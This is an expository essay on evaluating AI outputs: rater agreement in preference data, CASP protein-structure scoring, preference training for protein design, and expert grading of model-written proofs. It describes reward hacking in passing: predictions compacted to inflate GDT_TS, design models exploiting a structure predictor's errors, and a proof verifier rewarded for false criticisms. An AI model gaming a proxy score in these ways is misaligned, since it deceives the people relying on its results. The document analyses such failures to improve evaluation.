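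The comparisons weren't clearly more reliable than the single scores. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.48 for the single scores and 0.43 for the comparisons. Dsouza and Kovatchev also converted the scores into choices by checking which response had scored higher. Kappa was 0.38 for these indirect choices and 0.40 for the direct ones.

The two formats also produced different labels. A student's direct choice matched the choice implied by that student's own scores only 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as a separate answer. Part of the mismatch must be ordinary inconsistency, but the experiment can't show how much because the students didn't repeat either task in the same format. The response pairs that students disagreed on most also differed between formats, with an overlap of only about a quarter. The instructions deliberately left "quality" open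 to interpretation, and the raters were not specialists in the subjects of the responses, so physicians who score against a shared clinical standard might behave differently.

Comparisons do seem to help judges pick the best of several answers. Dekoninck and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write eight proofs for each problem and then select one. Judging the proofs separately raised the share of correct selections from 26% to 36%, and a tournament of pairwise comparisons raised it to 47%. This is probably because several proofs often get the same mark when judged separately, which makes the choice among them arbitrary, whereas a comparison forces the judge to look for a difference. The judge was a language model, so the result is only suggestive for human experts.

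### Does agreement limit a model's accuracy?

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used human choices between reports to train a model that writes rubrics for long research reports. Sixteen people with at least a master's degree compared 5,651 pairs of AI-written reports, with three people judging each pair. They were careful general readers more than specialists, though they could return pairs outside their expertise. The guidelines asked them to read both reports in full, suggested 10 to 15 minutes per pair and didn't allow ties.

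Any two raters agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Fleiss' kappa was 0.428 (95% confidence interval 0.412 to 0.444). Kappa was highest for law and regulation (0.503) and science and technology (0.476), and lowest for daily life (0.371) and the arts (0.348). With two options in random order, chance agreement is about 50%, so these kappas correspond to roughly 75% agreement on law and 67% on the arts. Lv and colleagues attribute the differences between fields to how easily raters can verify claims in each.

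All of these values depend on which reports the raters saw. Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each question, because a model learns more from close pairs than from pairs with an obvious winner. The same raters would have agreed much more on pairs of one good and one bad report.

Raters agreed on 71.4% of pairs, which Lv and colleagues argue is a practical upper limit on the accuracy of any model trained on these labels. Their best model chose the preferred report in 65.7% of new pairs. They conclude that it has closed most of the gap to that limit and that most of its remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs.

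The comparison is flawed because the two percentages measure different things. The 71.4% is how often one rater matches another, while the model's 65.7% is how often it matches the majority of three. A rater always matches the majority when the vote is unanimous, and does so two times out of three when it is split:

0.578 × 1 + 0.422 × 2/3 = 0.86

The average rater would therefore score 86% on the model's test. This score is inflated because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority. If raters are interchangeable and vote independently, a fourth rater whose vote was not counted would match the majority between 71% and 78% of the time.

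An ideal model could do better than a fourth person, since it could always pick the report that most people would prefer. Its best possible score depends on how disagreement is distributed across the pairs. Suppose everyone prefers the same report in 43% of pairs, and the other 57% are toss-ups. Two raters then agree 71.4% of the time, and no model can match the majority more often than that. If instead every pair would split a large crowd about 83 to 17, two raters still agree 71.4% of the time, but the ideal model matches a three-person majority 92% of the time. A developer cannot distinguish these cases with three votes per pair, and would need many more votes on at least a sample of pairs to find out how much its model could still improve.

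A model can agree with expert raters more often than they agree with each other. If two raters are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and err independently, they agree on 68%, but a model that is always right agrees with each of them on 80%. The belief that agreement between raters caps a model's performance is an old one, and it was the main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), a study of how people and programs label the mood of tweets.

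Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested the belief that agreement between raters limits how well a model can perform. They simulated raters who applied the same rule with considerable random noise. A simple statistical model learned from 1,000 of their labels and classified 100 new items. Averaged over 100 runs, its kappa with the raters was about 0.35, while the raters' kappa with each other was 0.16. Training averages out the noise, much as Goldberg's formulas outperformed the clinicians whose judgements they imitated. The model often kept its advantage when the raters had different thresholds, but lost it when it lacked too much of the information that the raters used. Runs with higher agreement between the raters still tended to produce better models (a correlation of 0.48).

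A model can also exceed the rate of agreement between experts by learning the habits of the particular experts who labelled its data. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) describes programs that classify recordings of brain activity as normal or abnormal. Earlier studies had found that human experts agree on 82% to 88% of such recordings. The programs scored above that range on a dataset labelled by a single team, probably because they could learn that team's way of judging. A high score against such labels may partly reflect the team's own mistakes.

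For the same reason, agreement between experts is a poor measure of human accuracy. Dekoninck and colleagues list their judges' 90.4% agreement as the human baseline for marking proofs, next to 90.8% for GPT-5. GPT-5 therefore matched a judge's marks about as often as a second judge did, but these figures don't measure how often either was right.

### Checks beyond agreement

The cheapest further check is to give raters the same item twice, far enough apart that they don't remember it. In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, raters agreed with themselves more than with each other in every dataset except one, which contained many low-quality labels. Low self-agreement shows that raters aren't applying a stable standard. High self-agreement is weaker evidence of quality, because a rater may well make the same mistake both times, such as overlooking the shared k in Proof B.

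Repeated ratings can also be used to calculate the Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index, which *Performance-based assessment of expertise* proposes for fields without known answers. It is based on the idea that experts should respond differently to different cases, and similarly each time they see the same case. The index divides a rater's discrimination by her inconsistency. In a simple version, discrimination is the variance of her average scores across items, and inconsistency is the average variance of her repeated scores for the same item.

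Suppose one lawyer scores three memos 3, 6 and 9, and later 4, 6 and 8. Her average scores for the memos are 3.5, 6 and 8.5, which have a variance of 6.25. The variance between her two scores for the same memo averages 0.33. Dividing the first variance by the second gives an index of about 19. A colleague who gives 5, 6 and 7 and later 7, 6 and 5 averages 6 on every memo and so gets an index of 0. A low index can therefore identify people who rate erratically or barely distinguish good work from bad. But a lawyer who scored memos purely by length would also get a very high index, even though she ignored their quality.

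Another approach estimates the right answers and each rater's skill together. Dawid and Skene published the best-known version in 1979. It starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority vote, and uses these answers to estimate how often each rater gives each label for each true answer. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to raters who appear more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

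The method's result can differ from the majority vote. Suppose the method estimates that Anna catches 90% of flawed proofs and that Ben and Carla each catch 50%, while all three pass 95% of sound ones. Anna calls a proof flawed and the other two pass it. These votes are (0.90/0.05) × (0.50/0.95)², or about 5, times as likely for a flawed proof as for a sound one. If half of all proofs are flawed, the probability that this one is flawed is about 83%.

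*Assessing rater performance without a 'gold standard' using consensus theory* applies a related method to X-rays of elbows. Its model assumes that each rater is equally good at recognising healthy and injured elbows, but its estimates held up well in 1,200 simulated datasets even when this was false. A more serious weakness of the basic Dawid–Skene method is its assumption that raters' errors are independent given the true answer. If most raters miss the same flaw, the method will accept their answer as correct and lower the estimated accuracy of the one rater who sees the flaw.

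Items with known answers avoid this problem if the answers are known to be correct. Lv and colleagues made such items 5% of every batch and planned to retrain raters who got fewer than 80% of them right in a sliding window of 50 items. But these answers were the research team's own opinions after long discussion, so the check measured agreement with the team. The items also came from the calibration set the raters had practised on, so some raters may have recognised them.

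Each rater also saw few known items. If the window means 50 known items, a rater would fill it only after 1,000 comparisons, about as many as each rater made in the entire project. If it means 50 comparisons of any kind, it contains two or three known items. Even with 50 known items the test is imprecise, because a rater whose true accuracy is 85% would score below 80% about one time in eight.

Planted errors come closest to measuring what agreement between raters misses. A developer takes an output that specialists have checked thoroughly, inserts a known flaw, such as a wrong dose or a citation to a case that doesn't support the argument, and mixes the result with ordinary work. The share of planted flaws that a rater fails to notice estimates her miss rate. If she misses 10 of 40, the estimate is 25%, with a 95% interval of roughly 14% to 40%. Some checked outputs have to be left unchanged,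 because otherwise a rater who marked everything as flawed would get a perfect score. The planted flaws also have to resemble the model's own. Two swapped digits in a dose are a different kind of error from a fluent argument built on a false premise, and raters may be good at catching only one of them.

The most direct test of validity is to compare ratings with what happens later. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* recommends clinical outcomes as one way to check its experts' labels. This comparison needs many cases because outcomes depend partly on luck. If patients recover 70% of the time on advice that physicians rated highly and 60% of the time on other advice, a study needs about 350 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The two groups must also be comparable, since physicians may rate advice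 more highly when the case is easy. Outcomes also exist only for advice that someone followed, so they can't show that a rater was wrong to reject a treatment plan that nobody tried.

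## Who judges a protein structure, people or experiments?

An experiment can determine a protein's shape whether or not anyone acted on a prediction of it, so structure prediction has an outside check that medical advice often lacks. A protein is a chain of amino acids, often hundreds long, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Structure prediction means predicting that shape from the order of the amino acids. AlphaFold, the best-known program for this, learned without human ratings. It was trained mostly on measured structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, and partly on its own more confident predictions.

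People have still done much of the work of judging predicted structures. The field's main test is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Structural biologists supply proteins whose structures aren't yet public, about 100 per round by the count in *Data to knowledge*. Research groups submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measured structures. According to the overview of the seventh round, *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, numerical scores generally can't settle a method's quality and usefulness on their own, so CASP leaves the final judgement to the assessors.

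### A score made of distances

The usual score is GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score. It uses one atom from each residue (each amino acid in the chain), the alpha carbon in the backbone. A program lays the prediction over the measured structure and finds how far each alpha carbon is from its true position. CASP's *rna help* gives the formula:

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

P1 is the percentage of residues within 1 ångström of their true positions, and P2, P4 and P8 are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring alpha carbons are a little under 4 ångströms apart.

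Suppose a protein has 100 residues, and a prediction places 40 of them within 1 ångström of their positions in the experimental structure, 60 within 2, 75 within 4 and 90 within 8. Its GDT_TS is (40 + 60 + 75 + 90) / 4, or 66.25. A residue that is half an ångström off counts in all four percentages, and one that is 3 ångströms off counts in two. The ten residues beyond 8 ångströms add nothing, whether they are off by 9 ångströms or 50.

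The result depends on how the program lays one structure over the other, so the program tries many positions and uses the best, as *i3Drefine Software for Protein 3D Structure Refinement and Its Assessment in CASP10* describes. This works badly for a protein with two parts joined by a hinge. If a prediction has both parts right but the hinge at the wrong angle, only one part can line up at a time, and the prediction may lose half its points. Another score, the local distance difference test (lDDT), avoids the problem by comparing distances between nearby atoms in the prediction with the same distances in the measured structure. According to *Data to knowledge*, scores of this type made possible CAMEO, a weekly test of prediction programs that runs without human assessors.

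### Scoring by eye

GDT_TS is least helpful on proteins that resemble no known structure, which CASP puts in a category called free modelling. Most predictions for these proteins used to be largely wrong, and assessors had to judge by eye which ones got something important right. In the seventh round, Neil Clarke compared GDT_TS with rankings by eye to find out where the two differ and how far down the GDT_TS list an assessor has to look.

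Under the rules in CASP's *9th Community Wide Experiment*, assessors worked mainly from numerical results but could add their own measures. Kinch, Shi and colleagues at the University of Texas Southwestern assessed free modelling in that round, held in 2010. *FM in CASP9* describes how they scored 15 protein domains (parts that fold as a unit) by eye. They left out repeated folds, short helical segments and targets that nobody had predicted well.

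One of these proteins, T0531, received 661 predictions, and the assessors scored all of them with what was effectively a rubric. They first listed the important features of the measured structure: three strands that zigzag side by side, short helices around them, and disulphide bonds that link distant parts of the chain. They then divided 26 points among these features. A prediction earned points for forming each helix or strand from the right residues, putting it in the right place and giving it the right contacts. It earned 1 point for a bend in one strand and up to 3 for the disulphides, with half a point for a pair that was close together but not bonded.

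Many predictions scored 0, and others scored about as much as a chance match of helices and strands would. The prediction ranked first by eye had the correct zigzag of strands and a GDT_TS of 38.7. The prediction with the highest GDT_TS, 42.7, came from the same research group but ranked only fifth by eye. Kinch and colleagues describe it as compacted and not "protein-like".

Some groups may have compacted their predictions on purpose. In a round-table discussion included in the same slides, a participant said that pulling loose loops and tails inwards raises GDT_TS. In the example above, moving the ten stray residues to within 8 ångströms of their true positions would add 2.5 points, even if that stretch of chain still had a completely wrong shape. The participant also said that predicted helices tended to be too long, because missing a helix lowers the score more than extending one too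 far. In programs with many adjustable settings, training on the score could have produced both tendencies automatically.

Other differences between the assessors' scores and GDT_TS reflected which features of a structure each gave more weight. One prediction for T0531 had a well-formed pair of strands but a misplaced helix and a missing strand. Another had its helices and strands in roughly the right arrangement, but each was poorly formed. The first had the higher GDT_TS, while the assessors gave the second more points. A biologist who wants to know which family a protein belongs to would probably prefer the assessors' choice, but a chemist who needs the exact shape of a small pocket might not.

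### A formula that imitates the assessors

Scoring CASP9's roughly 18,000 free-modelling predictions by eye would take an expert 300 hours at one minute each. In *An automatic method for CASP9 free modeling structure prediction assessment*, Cong, Kinch and colleagues (2011) add that manual scoring is subjective and cannot separate predictions of similar quality. They built a formula, the Quality Control Score (QCS), to assess the features an expert checks.

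QCS reduces each helix and strand to an arrow and compares the arrows in the prediction with those in the measured structure. It has six components:

- how far each helix or strand is from the centre of the protein
- how long each one is
- whether each residue belongs to the right type of structure
- the angles between pairs of arrows
- the distances at key points where two of them meet
- the contacts between individual residues

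The position component shows how the formula turns an error into a mark:

mark = 1 / (1 + ((predicted distance − true distance) / (0.5 × true distance))²)

If a helix is 10 ångströms from the centre and the prediction puts it at 15, the mark is 1 / (1 + 1²), or 0.5. The length component has the same form with 0.25 in place of 0.5, so a helix predicted a quarter too long also gets half marks. Stretching helices to be safe therefore loses more marks under QCS.

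Kinch and colleagues report a correlation of 0.80 between QCS and the manual scores, so QCS accounts for about 64% of the variation in the assessors' scores. Adjusting the weights of the six components improved the correlation by only 2%. Cong and colleagues found that QCS agreed with manual scores better than did GDT_TS and the other automatic scores used in earlier CASP rounds. The raw QCS and manual scores are not interchangeable, because on the fitted line a prediction with a manual score of 0 has a QCS of about 37, and one with the maximum manual score has a QCS of about 80.

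The same team scored the predictions by eye and then designed the formula from that experience, so some of the agreement comes from how the formula was made. A fairer test would use new proteins and assessors from outside the team. It would also help to know how closely two assessors' scores agree. If they correlate at about 0.80, QCS can stand in for an assessor as well as another assessor could, but if they correlate at 0.95, QCS misses a good deal that experts agree on.

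The predictions that scored highest on GDT_TS and on the new score, QCS, were usually similar to those the assessors judged best. One exception was the protein T0561, for which one prediction had a GDT_TS of 39.4 and a QCS of 67.4, and another had a GDT_TS of 30.9 and a QCS of 80.7. Kinch and colleagues considered the prediction with the higher QCS better because its overall arrangement was right.

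The final CASP9 ranking combined QCS with GDT_TS and other automatic scores, and the team suggested that this might be the first fully automated assessment of free modelling. CASP11 also combined QCS with other scores, according to CASP's *Discussion* of the category. Expert judgement still influenced these rankings, because Cong and colleagues had chosen which features QCS would reward.

### Preference training without raters

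Developers do train some protein models on preferences, usually to design proteins rather than predict their shapes. In a design task called inverse folding, the model receives a shape and proposes amino-acid sequences that should fold into it. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Protein Inverse Folding From Structure Feedback*, trained such a model as follows:

1. The design model proposes several sequences for a protein whose structure is known.
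2. A structure predictor, such as the program ESMFold, predicts the shape of each sequence.
3. Another program compares each predicted shape with the target and gives a TM-score, a measure of similarity from 0 to 1.
4. The developers sort the sequences by score, label the top half "chosen" and the bottom half "rejected", and pair them in order. Four sequences with scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30 give two pairs, 0.90 with 0.60 and 0.80 with 0.30.
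5. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the design model on these pairs, as it would on a rater's choices between two chatbot answers.

Two sequences for the same protein shape often share many amino acids, so lowering the probability of the rejected sequence also lowers the probability of the parts it shares with the chosen one. Xu and colleagues therefore added a term to the training objective that rewards the model for keeping the chosen sequence probable. Training on the chosen sequences alone raised the average TM-score on test proteins from 0.77 to 0.78, while training on pairs of chosen and rejected sequences raised it to 0.81. The gain was largest on proteins that the original model did badly on, where the average rose from 0.37 to 0.45.

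Preferences can also come from laboratory measurements. *g-DPO* (Ferragu, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) used measurements of how well protein variants withstand heat or how much protein cells produce. The 474 variants of one enzyme give 112,101 possible pairs, but many pairs differ in so many places that they reveal little about the effect of any single change. *g-DPO* therefore grouped variants with changes in similar places and compared them only within groups. The results matched those of ordinary DPO, but very small groups discarded useful comparisons and made the model worse.

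Physical calculations are a third source of preferences. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Protein Sequence Generation with LLM Preference Optimization*, aimed to generate proteins with a given function. They preferred one sequence to another only if it had both lower energy, a sign of stability, and a structure more like those of known proteins with that function. Sun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *EPO*, worked on the range of shapes a single protein moves through. They ranked whole lists of shapes by energy, because training on pairs tends to push a model towards only the lowest-energy shape.

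| Work | Source of the preferences | Reported result | How the result was measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Computation: similarity of predicted shape to the target | Average TM-score up from 0.77 to 0.81 | ESMFold's predictions |
| Ferragu and colleagues | Laboratory: heat stability or protein yield | Same quality as ordinary DPO, with training 1.7 to 5.4 times faster | Held-out measurements and new laboratory tests |
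| Liu and colleagues | Computation: energy and structural similarity | For proteins involved in phosphorylation, a TM-score of 94.1 out of 100, against 75.0 for the best competing model | Computed scores |
| Sun and colleagues | Computation: energy | On one benchmark, correlation with simulated variation in shape up from 0.48 to 0.51 | Computer simulations of moving proteins |

No rater chose between outputs in any of these projects. Only Ferragu and colleagues made new designs in the laboratory, and that test compared their method with ordinary DPO, so it doesn't show how much preference training itself improved the proteins. Sun and colleagues' gains were uneven. On the same benchmark, agreement with the simulations about weak contacts between residues fell from 0.51 to 0.45.

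Database labels can serve as preferences too. In *Enhancing Safe and Controllable Protein Generation via Knowledge Preference Optimization*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) aimed to stop a model from generating harmful proteins. They collected proteins that a public database marks with the keywords "toxin" or "antigen", and trained the model to prefer similar proteins without those labels. "Antigen" is a crude sign of harm, because an antigen is anything that the immune system can recognise, including the active part of many vaccines. The human judgement in this method comes from the people who annotated the database and those who chose the keywords.

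### When a predictor's score replaces the experiment

Structure predictors are cheap enough to run on thousands of sequences, but they make mistakes, and a design model trained on their scores can learn to exploit them. Suppose 10% of a model's designs fold as intended. The predictor passes 90% of these and wrongly passes 5% of the others, so 13.5% of all designs pass, and two-thirds of those are good. Now suppose that during training the model learns a pattern that the predictor misjudges, so 20% of the bad designs pass. The pass rate doubles to 27%, although the share of designs that fold as intended is still 10%. Only a third of the passing designs are now good, so a laboratory that makes them will waste two-thirds of its work instead of one-third.

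This effect may account for part of Xu and colleagues' results, since they also used ESMFold to predict the shapes of their test designs. One measure that doesn't depend on ESMFold, the share of amino acids that match the natural protein, rose from 53.6% to 55.2%. That modestly supports a real improvement, though a design can differ greatly from the natural sequence and still fold correctly.

A second predictor can catch some errors if training didn't use it, but predictors that learned from the same archive of structures may make the same mistakes. A correct shape doesn't guarantee that cells will produce the protein or that it will bind to anything. Ferragu and colleagues state that testing design models ultimately requires laboratory validation.

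Laboratory results also contain errors. Suppose two protein variants lose their shape at temperatures half a degree apart, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of half a degree. A single measurement of each will put them in the wrong order about 24% of the time. A developer can reduce these ordering errors by repeating measurements or discarding close pairs.

### Where people still decide

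Xu and colleagues describe the usual design process as generating many sequences, selecting the most promising and then paying for experiments on those few. Programs can do much of the selecting, but people decide which property matters and how much risk to accept. Medicinal chemists make similar choices about small molecules.

CASP9 offers some evidence of how well experts choose among predicted structures, although prediction programs have improved enormously since 2010. Groups with human involvement could see the automatic servers' predictions before submitting their own. Kinch and colleagues found that the groups that did better than the servers had mostly rescored and refined the servers' predictions. On some targets, ten or more expert groups matched or beat the best server. The best server prediction on those targets came from one of the two servers that had done best in the previous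 round, so the experts may have relied on the servers' reputations as much as on the structures.

The assessors also devised a simple rule that picked one of three servers based on the types of helix and strand that a program predicted for the protein. The rule would have placed seventh, ahead of many groups of specialists, although the assessors offered it as a joke and wrote it after seeing the results.

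Generating good predictions also turned out to be a different skill from recognising the best one. Group 96 led when the assessors counted each group's best prediction, but group 386 led when they counted only the prediction each group had listed first.

Judging designs well takes knowledge of structural biology, biophysics and laboratory practice. A structural biologist knows that a strand needs another strand beside it to bond with. This helps to explain why it was plausible to predict strands in a part of the protein T0581 where a standard program had wrongly predicted helices and the measured structure has strands. Judges need biophysics to tell whether a computed energy or a melting temperature means that a protein will be stable in use. Someone with laboratory experience can tell whether an experiment will answer the question. A design may appear not to bind, for instance, only because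 the cells made too little of it.

An expert interpreting a protein's function has to combine its structure with what is known about its relatives and its place in the cell, because two proteins can have similar shapes and do different jobs. CASP's seventh round had a separate assessor for predictions of function. An experiment can test a proposed function, but someone has to propose it first and choose a suitable test.

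Protein design contests could show how well experts pick designs compared with a computed score. Adaptyv Bio, a Swiss company that tests proteins for designers, has run contests in which entrants submit proteins meant to bind a chosen target, and the company measures how well a selection of them bind. Organisers could ask experts to rank the entries before any measurement, without seeing the computed scores. The laboratory would then test the experts' top choices, the highest-scoring designs and a random sample.

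Such a contest would have to be large. If 20% of the experts' picks bind and 10% of the computer's do, the laboratory needs to test about 200 designs from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The random sample would help show how many good binders the experts had rejected.

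## How reliably do people grade contest and coursework proofs?

Training a model on proofs written in prose requires graders who can read them, because a proof checker such as Lean can confirm a proof only if it is written in a formal language. In 2025 language models were much better at writing proofs in ordinary mathematical prose than in formal language. On problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate contest, Dekoninck and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote acceptable prose proofs almost 83% of the time. The best formal model in their comparison solved fewer than 19% of the problems, although a private system with more elaborate methods had reached 50%.

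### Right answers with wrong proofs

Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the same trick fails for almost every other fraction. People solving olympiad problems can also reach a correct answer without valid reasoning. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) points out that guessing a short answer is often much easier than deriving it, and that many problems have no short answer.

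Dekoninck and colleagues tested how often models' correct answers were backed by valid proofs, using problems from four contests that normally mark only the final answer. They had people check the reasoning in the solutions that reached the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 scored about equally well on final answers, but when the proof also had to be valid, Gemini lost 8% of its score and o3 lost almost 30%.

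Checking an answer against a key is also far easier to automate. When Luong and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for this, its grades matched the human ones on 791 of 800 solutions. Their main results for proofs still relied on expert marks.

A grader has to check that every step follows. In one proof, DeepSeek's model R1 needed to show that a quantity was at least 2. It had established that the quantity was at least 3 − S/3 and that S was at least 3. The second fact makes 3 − S/3 at most 2, so the result doesn't follow, but R1 wrote "at least" and finished the argument. The grader also has to notice when a general claim rests only on examples. Grok 3 Mini tried a few triangles, attributed the mismatches to rounding and concluded that the result held for all acute triangles. The grader has to check citations too. In more than 15 solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same geometry problem from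 2004, often where the question had nothing to do with geometry and the model appeared to be stuck.

Incorrect solutions written by models seldom include a warning to the grader that the attempt failed. Dekoninck and colleagues analysed more than 1,700 incorrect solutions and found an admission of failure in 114, of which 109 came from o3.

Sometimes the problem itself is faulty. One problem in *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) is to prove that the number of alternating orderings of the numbers 1 to n, which go up and down by turns, equals an alternating sum. The sum is the number of orderings with no descents, minus the number with one descent, plus the number with two, and so on. For n = 2, there is one ordering with no descents (1, 2) and one with a single descent (2, 1), so the sum is 0, although alternating orderings exist. The claim fails for every even n, so any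 "proof" of it as stated must contain an error. Under the rubric, graders must look for such a proof.

### Thirteen judges and 5,062 proofs

The Open Proof Corpus, by Dekoninck and colleagues, is the largest of these studies. Over four weeks, 13 judges marked 5,062 proofs that six language models had written for 1,010 problems. Every judge had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stages of selection for it. About 84% of the problems were at school level. The rest came from undergraduate contests, and only judges with the right background marked those proofs.

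A judge saw the problem, the official solution if there was one, and the proof, but not the name of the model that wrote it. The judge marked the proof correct or incorrect and gave a short reason. Partway through the project, most judging screens also began to show an AI-written list of possible issues.

"Correct" meant that the proof would earn at least 5 of 7 points in an olympiad, so a proof could pass with a small calculation error or a missing case that was easy to settle. Judges had to fail a proof if it called a step trivial when it wasn't, left out heavy algebra, generalised from a pattern without proving it or cited a theorem that couldn't be found with a quick search. Because the models had been told not to skip steps, judges were to assume that a model couldn't have filled in any step it skipped.

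Judges could abstain if they lacked the expertise or found a proof too convoluted, and could mark a verdict as uncertain, which they did for fewer than 3% of proofs. Abstention is sensible, but it may inflate the agreement figures, because the proofs that are hardest to follow are the most likely to be left out.

Before the main grading, four experienced judges marked about 300 proofs, about 35% of them twice, to find ambiguities in the instructions. Over the whole project, about 10% of proofs got a second mark, and the 90.4% agreement and the estimated 5% error rate per judge are based on these. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and clarified the instructions where they had caused one, but most disagreements came from judges overlooking errors, which clearer instructions couldn't prevent.

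The pace may have contributed. Counting the second marks, the average judge made about 430 judgements, or 21 on each of 20 working days. A judge who marked for eight hours a day would have had 22 minutes per proof, and one who marked for three hours would have had about 8. The workload was uneven, so the busiest judges must have worked longer or faster. However, there were about five proofs per problem, and a judge who has understood the problem while marking the first can read the next four more quickly. Dekoninck and colleagues didn't vary the time per proof, so their data can't show how many errors judges would have caught by reading more slowly.

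### Finer scales and harder material

QEDBench covers ten subjects at upper-undergraduate and early-graduate level, from differential equations to graph theory. Five models each attempted 272 problems. The 48 graders had doctorates, were working towards them or had taken doctoral courses, and each graded only problems from the areas they published in. Where possible, two experts independently marked each problem's solutions, and a third settled disagreements. The work took over 1,000 hours, or roughly 45 minutes of expert time per proof. At the $90 median hourly rate for mathematics and science roles, this comes to about $66 a proof.

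QEDBench's graders chose from six scores: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1. A proof that leaves a fine point unexplained gets 0.9, and one with a small, isolated mistake gets 0.75. Gonzalez and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.9, so the first proof passes and the second fails. The Open Proof Corpus, however, would pass a proof with one small, fixable slip in a calculation. This difference alone means that pass rates from the two collections aren't comparable.

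Gonzalez and colleagues compare language models with the score the experts settled on, but don't compare the experts with each other. The best evidence on how closely people agree on a fine scale is *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, October 2026). Ospanov, Feng and colleagues took official solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors that should lose a set number of points under the marking scheme. Two annotators graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7.

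The two graders gave the same score to 58% of the 48 solutions and came within one point on 85%. They differed by at least three points on about three solutions. Weighted kappa was 0.76. All these figures are imprecise because there were so few solutions. The task may also have been easier than ordinary grading, because a flawed copy of an official solution can be compared with the original more easily than a new argument can. Still, two careful people with a detailed marking scheme seem to differ often by a point, and occasionally by enough to change a failing score into a good one.

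Luong and colleagues' IMO-GradingBench has far more proofs but only one human grade for each. It contains 1,000 AI-written solutions to 30 olympiad-style problems, which experts scored from 0 to 7. To reduce noise, the researchers converted the scores into four labels, anchored at 7 (correct), 6 (almost), 1 (partial) and 0 (incorrect). They chose roughly equal numbers of proofs with each label, which is useful for testing graders but means that the share of good proofs doesn't show how well the models did.

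Graders of ordinary homework must also judge clarity, because students need to learn to write clearly as well as correctly. Gohr, Lawn and colleagues (2026) write in *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* that more advanced students usually mark the work, often take one to two weeks and give feedback of uneven quality. Their system, which Imperial College London uses on its homework platform, comments on correctness, style and presentation. By their measures, its feedback on early undergraduate homework was about as good as that of human experts, but it had significant gaps on more advanced and unusual questions. This suggests that language models can help with routine marking, but it doesn't show how often two teaching assistants would give the same script the same mark. The olympiad figures are a doubtful guide to that, since those graders had more experience and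 more detailed instructions than many teaching assistants.

### Training a grader on expert marks

Dekoninck and colleagues used 1,733 of their marked proofs to train a small open model with 8 billion parameters. The model graded each proof ten times, and reinforcement learning made the gradings that matched the human verdict more probable. On 292 proofs of other problems, a single grading matched the human verdict 70.7% of the time before training and 83.8% after. Taking the majority of five gradings raised the trained model to 88.1%, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. If 5% of the human marks are wrong, even a perfect grader would match only about 95% of them.

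The improvement was much smaller on unfamiliar material. On 560 proofs from the Putnam, a contest almost absent from the training data, a single grading by the trained model agreed with the human marks 75.0% of the time, against 72.1% for the original model. The model had probably learned more about school olympiads and the judges' conventions for them than about checking proofs in general.

DeepSeekMath-V2 began with the same kind of data. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems, generated proofs and had mathematicians mark a sample of the proofs to train the verifier, the model that marks proofs. At first the verifier's reward depended only on its mark. It would have received full reward for giving 0 to Proof B, the flawed proof about odd numbers, on the false grounds that 4k + 2 isn't always even. The proof's real flaw is that it uses the same k for both odd numbers.

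To prevent this, DeepSeek used the mathematicians' ratings of the verifier's criticisms to train a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the alleged faults exist and justify the mark. The verifier's reward became

reward = (1 − |its mark − the expert's mark|) × the meta-verifier's score for its criticism

provided that the answer followed the required format. The false objection to Proof B now earns nothing if the meta-verifier recognises it as false. After this change, the average score for criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the marks stayed as accurate as before. But the scores came from the meta-verifier itself, whose approval the verifier had been learning to win. Fresh scores from mathematicians would have been stronger evidence.

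Experts also became a bottleneck as the problems got harder and the errors subtler. For new proofs, DeepSeek ran the verifier many times and used the meta-verifier to confirm any fault it reported. A proof got the lowest mark that enough confirmed criticisms supported, or full marks (1) if none were confirmed. DeepSeek sent unclear cases to experts or left them out. If a single pass has a 30% chance of detecting a certain flaw, 16 independent passes have a 99.7% chance of detecting it at least once. Repetition doesn't help with flaws the verifier cannot detect, and a proof with only such flaws gets full marks.

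In the last two rounds of training, these automatic marks replaced human marks entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic marks agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks.

The model that writes the proofs was also trained to grade them. A correct proof was worth 0.76 of its reward, and an accurate self-assessment was worth the other 0.24. A worthless proof earned 0.24 if the self-assessment correctly described its failure, and nothing if it called the proof correct. Experts then marked the finished system's best proofs. The system solved five of the six problems of the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human contestant scored 90. These expert marks support the training method more directly than the meta-verifier's scores do.

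### Which way do LLM judges err?

GPT-5 matched the human marks in the Open Proof Corpus about as often as a second judge did, but some models did no better than a judge that failed every proof. Such a judge would have scored 64%, because 64% of the test proofs were incorrect, and the older GPT-4.1 scored 61.4%. Models also tended to grade their own proofs least accurately. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the human mark on 91.6% of o3's proofs but only 79.4% of its own.

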